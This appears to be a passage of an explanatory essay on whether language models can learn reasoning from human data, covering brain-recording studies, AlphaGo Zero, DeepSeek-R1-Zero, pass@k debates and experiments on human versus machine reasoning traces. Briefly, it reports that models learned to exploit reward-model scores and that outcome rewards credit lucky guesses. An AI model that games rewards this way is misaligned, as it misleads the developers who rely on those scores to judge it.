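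Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but a more modest explanation fits their results just as well. The brain's response to a sentence depends on the sentence's grammar and meaning, so a model that has to lose whatever predicts the response is likely to lose some grammar and meaning too. This would happen even if a model could learn everything in brain recordings from text.

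A better test of whether the brain responses contain anything more is to train a model towards them and compare it with the original. Merlin and Toneva also did this, and the brain-tuned model did better than the original in most settings but worse in some. It beat the control models in every setting, but their training might have damaged them.

### How much of the signal can a model predict?

Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any model could reach. The usual method is to present the same thing several times and see how much of the response repeats. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for an average of $n$ presentations as

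$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the repeating signal and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise variance is four times the signal variance. With one presentation the ceiling is about 0.45, which means that a perfect model would explain only 20% of the variation in the recording. With twelve presentations it rises to about 0.87, or 75% of the variation.

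A photograph can feasibly be shown twelve times, but repetition is much less useful for studying reasoning, because anyone who has solved the car problem once will remember the answer the next time. Maier and colleagues note that pictures have a milder version of this problem, because the brain may respond differently to familiar ones.

The ceiling on how much of an fMRI signal a model can predict varies between parts of the brain and rises with the number of repetitions. Maier and colleagues show that common methods can underestimate it. The problem is worst when the repetitions come from different people, because their brains express the same response in different patterns and the methods count some of that difference as noise. In this case the available methods give only a lower bound, which may be why papers often report models that score above the estimated ceiling. Maier and colleagues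 recommend reporting a range instead. If a model's correlation is 0.3 and the lower bound on the ceiling is 0.5, the model has reached between 30% and 60% of the best possible score. They checked their analysis on recordings of people looking at images and watching television, so it may not apply exactly to language.

An error in the ceiling would mostly cancel out of Moussa and Toneva's 50% improvement, because they divided the scores from before and after tuning by the same estimates. The error would affect any claim about how close their model is to a perfect one.

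For anyone who hopes to record thinking, the definition of noise is a bigger problem than the exact ceiling. Maier and colleagues count as noise everything in the response that isn't reproducible, including brain activity that has nothing to do with what the person is seeing or hearing. If a listener starts thinking about her childhood halfway through a story, that counts as noise, and so does a sudden doubt about something the narrator said earlier. This definition makes sense for studying how brains process stories, but a developer who wanted the listener's own thoughts would be throwing away much of them.

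### Recording speech and brain activity together

fMRI is also too slow to show the order of quick steps. The speaker in the car problem might get from "forty-five" to "it's slower going out" in two or three seconds. That is only one or two images, and because blood flow peaks about six seconds after the event that causes it, the responses to the two thoughts would overlap. A live report gives the order directly.

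Recording both at once would help with the timing. *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts*, a 2026 preprint, describes scans of 118 people who said whatever came into their minds for ten minutes. The transcripts give the time of each word, matched to the brain images, and a language model rated the thoughts for their emotional and sensory content. The researchers offer the data for studying spontaneous thought, speech and differences between people. In their checks, they saw activity in the expected brain regions, and the language model's ratings agreed with human ones. These checks support the quality of the data but don't test whether an AI model could learn anything about thinking from it.

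The dataset is also small for that purpose. It contains about 20 hours of recordings in total but only ten minutes from each person, whereas Moussa and Toneva's three main participants provided about 16 hours each. In their study, training on several people predicted new listeners better than training on one person, but only with more than about six hours of stories. The 118 people also weren't trying to solve anything, so their thoughts don't lead to an answer that a developer could check.

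A larger dataset of people solving problems would still depend on what they said. If one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had been in a scanner and said she liked the knit, the dataset would have paired her brain images with that reason, and a model trained on it would have learned the wrong reason for her choice.

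## Can a model learn to reason without being shown human reasoning?

Records of human thinking are hard to collect and leave a lot out, so some researchers would rather train models without them. They argue that a model given many problems and a way to check its answers can find its own way of reasoning, perhaps a better one than ours.

### The argument from history

The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton sees a repeated pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a task into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

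In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching deeply through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess complained that this wasn't how people played. In speech recognition, statistical systems outperformed those built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton objects to researchers putting knowledge in by hand, or "building in how we think we think". A language model picks up rules of reasoning from text without anyone writing them in, and Sutton counts learning from huge training sets among the methods that succeeded. People who favour training on human text can therefore cite the essay too. Its ending is harder to reconcile with their view, because Sutton asks for AI systems that can discover things as people do, instead of systems that contain what people have discovered.

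### AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go allowed a direct comparison between learning from people and learning alone. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo, a program that had started by learning to predict human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules and began with random play. DeepMind (2017) described the new technique as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

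Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program taught itself. In each position, a neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses these guesses to look ahead through 1,600 simulations, and usually finds stronger moves than the network did. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to reduce

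$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first part compares the predicted result $v$ with the actual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ with the probability $\pi_a$ that the search gave that move. (A further term keeps the network's parameters small.) The second part has the same form as the loss for fine-tuning a language model on human examples. AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search, which grew stronger as the network improved.

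For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, to predict the human player's move instead of the search's. It matched professional players' moves in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained network within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Training a network to predict people rewards it as much for matching their mistakes as for matching their best moves, so its predictions can improve without its play improving.

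The human games came from amateurs, so a network trained on stronger players might have done better. AlphaGo Master is a stronger comparison because it started from human games and then improved by playing itself. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games hadn't kept it at a human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used features that its developers designed by hand, so the match doesn't show how much the human games held it back.

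AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players already knew, including standard corner sequences, and it eventually favoured some variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early, only much later in its training.

It had two advantages that are rare outside games. The rules specified exactly what each move would do, and every finished game had a clear winner. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

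### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the same approach can work on open-ended problems, and that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One reason they give is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. They also point out that existing data can't contain a theorem nobody has thought of yet.

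Human judgement can also limit what a model learns. If an expert scores a model's suggestions before anyone tries them, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that depend on consequences. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is still giving human feedback, but that feedback is more informative than the opinion of an expert who only reads the recipe.

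They also worry that models will inherit human mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Even when human reasoning is correct, they doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect self-taught systems to find better ones.

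The historical example is a good argument for letting models test their beliefs, but a weaker one for withholding human reasoning from them. People got from belief in spirits to quantum mechanics by starting from inherited ideas and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton credit the experiments. AlphaProof, their main example from mathematics, also started from human work. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

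Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier self-taught agents never progressed from games and simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models a breadth those agents lacked. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His interest in that question is partly scientific, and a developer who only wants a working model doesn't have to answer it.

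### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI tried the idea on a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it argues that relying on human-annotated reasoning traces "hinders scalability" and introduces "cognitive biases", and that the performance of a model that copies them is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". It adds that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. The polished solution to the car problem, for example, never mentions 45.

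DeepSeek-AI therefore took a base model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and went straight to reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step of the training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The prompt told it to reason first and then answer, but not how to reason.
2. Fixed rules scored each attempt. It earned one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
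3. Each attempt received the weight described earlier: its reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation.
4. The optimiser made attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, within limits on how far one update could move the model.

If every attempt follows the format, the format reward cancels out and only the answers matter. The weights then depend on how hard the question is for the model:

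| Right answers out of 16 | Weight of each right answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weigh | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to weigh |

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a very large weight, so the model learns a lot from the method it used. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

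A common alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward from an unfinished attempt. This takes a lot of computation, and the reward is hard to predict when the model may later retract what it has written. DeepSeek-AI also did not use a reward model to score reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scores during long training runs.

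R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Both results are well above the average human competitor's. Part of the improvement was a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt. The model's reasoning also grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, though DeepSeek-AI did not specifically reward them.

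This is strong evidence that a developer can get good reasoning without paying people to write it out. It is weaker evidence that human reasoning biases or caps a model, because a model's success without human traces doesn't show that they would have harmed it. DeepSeek-AI's next model, DeepSeek-R1, was first trained on a few thousand traces rewritten in a more conversational, human style to make its reasoning readable, and it scored slightly higher, at 79.8%. But those traces were R1-Zero's own reasoning reworded, so the result doesn't show whether human reasoning imposes a cap.

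### What the base model had already read

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero did not start from nothing. Random play is enough to start learning Go because one side wins every game, however badly both play. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never answer an exam question correctly, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would score zero and training would never get started.

The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If $p$ is 15.6%, the base model's average on AIME, the chance is about 93%. It falls to 15% if $p$ is 1%, and to about 1 in 60,000 if $p$ is one in a million. The model must be able to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can teach it to do so reliably.

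DeepSeek-V3-Base got this initial ability from 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books, though some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says that this pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". As a result, the model could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero shows that developers can do without specially annotated traces, but not that a model can learn to reason without human thought, because its pretraining data contained an enormous amount of it.

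People also supplied many of the questions and answers. DeepSeek-AI's training data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions at every level up to international Olympiads. The data excluded proofs because they are hard to check automatically. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers now often use this kind of training and attributes part of its success to choosing tasks with checkable rewards.

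Skipping annotated traces can't keep human biases out of a model that has already read human text. Researchers have found such biases in language models. Reinforcement learning can remove a bias that produces wrong answers to the training questions. A model that kept averaging the two speeds in the car problem would lose reward each time it answered 45. But the training doesn't penalize a bias that never affects a checkable answer.

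### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If training mainly picks out good solutions that a base model can already produce, it may not teach the model to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

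| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better to use, since most users want the right answer on the first try. But it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model would almost certainly solve given 256 attempts.

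Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On mathematics tests, trained models did better on the first attempt, in one comparison by nearly 30 percentage points. Their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more likely to find some solutions it could already find, and often less likely to find others. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new reasoning patterns from a stronger one.

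A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem may guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models credit for such guesses. They count an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They report that, by this stricter measure, training helps however many attempts the models get.

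Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one attempt had sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also saw base models catch up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the hand-checked samples are too small to tell us how much it explains.

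Both groups could be partly right. After training, a model might be able to reach the same answers as before, but reach more of them by sound reasoning and fewer by luck. Pass@k would miss that improvement. But rewarding only the answer can't ensure sound reasoning, because it also rewards lucky guesses. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

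The results of Yue and colleagues were also obtained with the training methods and fairly small models of early 2025. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The dispute matters less for the value of human reasoning than it first appears, because the models on both sides had already been pretrained, and neither result suggests that reinforcement learning could have replaced pretraining.

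### Cooperating with people

Self-taught systems have a different problem when they need to work with people. In Go, a player with the best strategy will do well against any opponent, but in a cooperative game, the best move depends on what the partner is about to do. Programs that have only practised with each other may have habits that no human shares.

Suppose two cooks work in a narrow kitchen that forms a ring. They can carry food around it if both walk in the same direction, but otherwise they block each other. Two programs that train together might both learn to walk clockwise and never collide. But if 80% of people walk anticlockwise, either program will get stuck when paired with one of them. More practice together won't help, because the programs already coordinate perfectly with each other.

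In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. Agents that trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people, cooperated with people better.

Agents can also learn to work with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play the cooking game Overcooked with a varied group of self-taught partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. The agent worked better with people than one trained with a model of human play. Practice with varied partners seems to be enough in a small kitchen, where the number of habits to learn is limited.

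Diplomacy is much more complicated. Seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need allies to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent without human data to play the version in which players can't send messages. The method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant, but with seven players the agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

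A follow-up in 2022 used human games to keep self-play close to human habits. The agent maximises the expected value of its moves, minus a penalty for departing from the way people play. In a simplified form, this gives the rule

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses move $a$, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose it, $Q(a)$ is its expected value, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent sticks to human play. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the moves are equally good, the agent keeps the same proportions. The rarer move has to be worth about $1.39\lambda$ more before the agent chooses it as often as the common one.

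In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two agents trained this way each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Self-play had made the agents stronger, and the human games used in training had kept their moves close to what the other players expected.

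## Is human-written reasoning a good teacher?

R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, but only because it could already solve some of its training problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and a developer may have to show the model a worked solution written by a person or another model. In direct comparisons so far, models have usually learned more from the model-written solutions, sometimes even when the final answer was wrong.

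### Fifty problems, written up four times

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to produce human reasoning that a model could learn from. The team, from the chip maker Nvidia and several universities, recruited volunteers who were former mathematics competitors. The volunteers wrote up solutions to 50 problems from an online forum, most of them between the AIME and the USA Mathematical Olympiad in difficulty. One problem asks for every whole-number solution of $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$.

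In version 1, the volunteers described their thinking in as much detail as they could and were told not to copy the style of reasoning models. Version 2 divided each solution into phases with headings such as "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach". Version 3 added a section near the start for trying special cases, which teachers often recommend to pupils who are stuck. The team had noticed that people tend to give a conclusion before supporting it, so for version 4 they rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

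The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. For comparison, they used traces on the same 50 problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model by the same developer. The "majority" column gives the score for the most common of the model's 64 answers to each problem.

| Training data | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
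|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw sample traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
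| Traces by a reasoning model | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model that does not write long chains of thought, scored 11.7% on single attempts. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4% without fine-tuning when the researchers put 20 of the machine traces in its prompt. So training on the human write-ups worked about as well as no training, and none of the revisions helped.

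Du and colleagues suspect that the problem was partly inconsistency. Several people wrote the solutions, each in their own way, and 50 examples are too few for a model to learn what they have in common. The results of machine editing give this some support. The researchers asked a model to keep the human text and add moments of self-checking. The model also shortened the solutions by cutting repetition, and accuracy rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more uniform structure and remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work.

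The comparison was not quite even. Du and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, by trying several values on the machine traces. They used the same rate for the human text, although a different one might have worked better there. When trained on the machine traces, the model scored only 6.5% at ten times the chosen rate and 8.5% at a tenth of it.

The 50 examples also probably didn't teach the model much mathematics. Twenty machine traces were enough to reach 17.1%, whereas the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gained little or nothing from the same data. The traces seem to have prompted the larger model to use abilities it had acquired in pretraining. Human solutions may be a poor way to elicit existing abilities but still a good source of ideas that a model lacks.

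### Right answers, wrong answers and paraphrases

Chandra and colleagues used far more examples and smaller models. Their human text came from three standard datasets: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, solve each problem 64 times. Where both existed, they picked one attempt with a right final answer and one with a wrong one. They also asked the model to paraphrase some of the human solutions without adding details.

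The table shows the best test accuracy that each model reached.

| Test | Model | Human solutions | Machine traces, wrong answers | Machine traces, right answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% | |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% | |
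| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% | |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% | |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% | |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

Again, the human solutions added little to what the models could already do. With four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama scored 19%, the same as they scored after training on thousands of human solutions.

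The advantage of machine traces in *Shape of Thought* is not uniform. Qwen2.5-1.5B did no better with them on MATH or GSM8K, perhaps because it was already good at both. The table also shows maximum scores. The averages that Chandra and colleagues report are closer together for Llama on MATH: 17% with human solutions, 18% with correct machine answers and 15% with wrong ones.

A reasoning trace with a wrong answer can be a better lesson than one with a right answer. One problem in MATH asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, if the four must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. One machine-written trace divides the problem into the proper cases, but twice counts six ways to pick two courses from three, when there are only three ways, and ends with 15. Another counts the same three course selections three times and gets 9, which happens to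 be right. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from Gemma-2-27B. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning.

A model can learn from traces that include some bad reasoning, but too much lowers its score. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B write deliberate nonsense, such as multiplying a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. When a quarter of the training traces were nonsense, Gemma-2-2B still scored 18% on MATH. It scored 14% when half were nonsense and 8% when all were.

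### Distance from the model's own distribution

Chandra and colleagues think machine traces teach better partly because they are more like what the model would have written itself. The training loss roughly measures this likeness, because less likely tokens add more to it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

Take one step of the car problem in two wordings, "The total time is 3 hours" and "Three hours at the wheel altogether". Suppose that each has six tokens, and that the model gives every token of the plain version a probability of 0.5 and every token of the unusual one 0.1. The plain version costs 4.2 and the unusual one 13.8, although they contain the same arithmetic. Training then works hardest on the difference in wording. The standard loss raises a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability,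 so it pushes each unusual token almost twice as hard:

| Probability of the token | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Push under the standard loss, $1 - p$ | Push under the loss $-p$, $p(1 - p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

When Chandra and colleagues began training Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the average loss per token was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on machine-written traces with correct answers. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.57.

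However, a low starting loss does not make a text worth learning from. The deliberate nonsense started at a loss of 0.59, almost the same as the good traces, but training on it made the model much worse. A text that the model was certain to write has a loss of zero, so training on it teaches the model nothing.

Unlikely tokens are not always a distraction, either. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the standard loss with the alternative in the last column of the table, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens. The alternative worked better on simple solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, but much worse on traces that averaged 9,062 tokens and often contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Yu and colleagues think the unlikely tokens in a short solution are mostly noise, whereas many of those in a long one mark points where the reasoning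 changes direction. Two of the models also wrote much longer responses with the alternative loss, which suggests they had not learned when to stop.

Human reasoning contains both kinds of unlikely token. The model can assign the same low probability to an odd turn of phrase and a clever idea, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why might machine traces teach better?

One explanation, given by Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, is that experts skip steps that a human reader can fill in and leave out their backtracking. Imitating such solutions pushes a model to skip steps that it still needs. They say this badly damages a model that has already learned to reason at length.

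The missing search can't be the whole explanation, because machine solutions without much search also beat the human ones. The Gemma-2-27B traces that Chandra and colleagues print are mostly tidy lists of steps. The non-reasoning model in Du and colleagues' study also wrote tidy solutions, and training on them produced a score of 12.3%, though there were 50 times as many of them. Adding the appearance of a search didn't help either. When Du and colleagues had a model insert self-checks into those solutions, or work a wrong attempt into a right one, the scores stayed between 11.1% and 12.4%.

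The volunteers' "But wait..." may have failed for a similar reason. A solver who already knows the answer can choose a wrong turn that makes a neat story and may forget the mistakes that took up the time. Version 4 gives the steps in a plausible order of discovery, which is not necessarily how anyone found the solution.

A study of Greek-language models shows how easy it is to measure the appearance of reasoning instead of its value. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, score traces with the formula

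$$S = 0.40\,b + 0.25\,v + 0.25\,p + 0.10\,\ell$$

where $b$ records whether the text contains signs of backtracking, $v$ does the same for checking, $p$ is the share of the text in flowing prose instead of numbered lists, and $\ell$ depends on length. Human-written justifications of answers to commonsense questions averaged 0.27. When a commercial model solved the same questions afresh, with a prompt that asked for its thinking, the average was 0.68.

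But $S$ does not measure whether the reasoning is correct or whether a model learns from it. A text with no backtracking or checking can't score above 0.35, however good it is. The spoken report on the car problem, with its "Hm" and its correction of 45, is meant to be a person's speech, yet it would score at least 0.65 if the software recognised the correction. The human score is therefore probably low more because the texts are justifications written for a reader than because people wrote them.

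Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested whether traces with higher $S$ make better training data. They trained one model on the 15,607 traces with the highest scores and another on the same number chosen at random. The models averaged 69.5% and 69.0%, so selection made no clear difference. But the random traces had an average $S$ of 0.587, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do if trained on traces that score as low as the human justifications.

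The evidence for unfamiliar wording is more direct, though not all of it is strong. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned better from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) replaced a strong model's reasoning with reasoning in the style of the learner's own model family and kept the answers the same. Scores rose by 3.7 and 7.1 points on two programming tests, but the experiment was small, with one training run per condition.

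Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases are the closest thing to a direct test on human text. They helped every model for which the paper gives a result, by between 3 and 18 points. Yet on MATH, they reduced perplexity, another measure of how surprising a text is to the model, by only about 3%, a small change to explain a rise in accuracy from 30% to 37%. In the paper's example, the paraphrase also ends with a "Final Answer" line in the format specified in the prompt, which the human solution lacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the right format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that missing answer lines accounted for a large share of several apparent differences in their models' accuracy.

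The remaining explanation is that machine traces share a structure that human write-ups lack. Du and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of the QwQ traces at a time. Training on traces with wrong answers gave a score of 21.2%, slightly higher than the 19.3% for traces with right answers. When they deleted the ten most common phrases such as "but wait", the score was still 18.7%. Easy problems worked as well as hard ones, and five solutions to each of ten problems worked as well as one solution to each of fifty. Longer traces helped slightly. Du and colleagues concluded that what matters is a consistent underlying pattern of reasoning.

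Yu and colleagues found the same on a much larger scale. They had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained other models on either the 22,222 right solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones. Training on only wrong solutions even raised one model's accuracy on the training problems themselves from 13.1% to 34.6%. Training on problems that a model could already solve at least seven times out of eight helped about as much as training on a random selection.

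Yu and colleagues' explanation, the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that long traces mainly teach a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. A Llama model also improved when trained on traces from the Qwen model, so the traces didn't have to come from the learner's own model family. But Yu and colleagues did not compare machine traces with human ones, so their results don't show that people's reasoning lacks the useful structure. It is also unclear what that structure is. Traces with wrong answers still have it, as do traces with stock phrases removed, and so far nobody has managed to add it by editing.

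The explanations are compatible, and the scores in Du and colleagues' study suggest how they might combine. Training on human write-ups gave a score of about 5%, the edited version up to 10%, a non-reasoning model's solutions about 12%, and a reasoning model's traces 19%. Unfamiliar or inconsistent wording could plausibly account for most of the gap between 5% and 12%, since neither the human write-ups nor the non-reasoning model's solutions contain much real search. The gap between 12% and 19% separates ordinary solutions from long exploratory ones, and the missing search and the missing structure may be much the same thing there. This division is rough because the datasets also differed in size and length.

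### Expert solutions in the model's own words

If people's wording is the problem, a developer could keep their ideas and change the words. Mendes and colleagues did this with human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each.

Their method has two stages. First, a copy of the model reads the human solution and writes its own as if solving the problem unaided, filling in the skipped steps. Reasoning models tend to mention a solution they have been shown, so for them, the model being trained writes the trace without seeing the solution. A copy that has seen it checks each token and replaces any to which it assigns too low a probability. The resulting trace keeps the trained model's habits, including its self-corrections, but follows the expert's approach.

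The rewritten traces have a flaw of their own. A model that knows the next result may force its way there, for example by dropping an inconvenient term. The second stage therefore trains the learner towards one copy of itself and away from another:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ D(\text{learner}, \text{full}) - \gamma\, D(\text{learner}, \text{results}) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The "full" copy is given the whole expert solution, while the "results" copy is given only the key intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training discourages such jumps.

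The trained model beat the original on every mathematics test, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the same hard problems made the model less likely to find an answer when given many attempts. Mendes and colleagues also trained reasoning models on 669 proofs by a coach of the US Olympiad team, a task where no program could have checked an answer. Across their experiments, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 31%.

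This is the best evidence so far that human reasoning can teach a model something it could not easily find for itself. The model learned from what the experts worked out, not from how they wrote it down. The result also suggests that a developer doesn't need a record of how the experts searched for a solution, because the model can do its own search. The solutions are still expensive to write, though, and Mendes and colleagues say that a single one could cost $1,000 or more.

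### What would a fair test of think-aloud data need?

The human data in these experiments consists of solutions or justifications written after the fact, which are an unreliable record of how anyone reached an answer. None of the experiments used transcripts of human thinking as it happens. Such transcripts might be worse training data, because they are fragmentary and even less like a model's own writing, or they might be better, because they show people actually searching for an answer.

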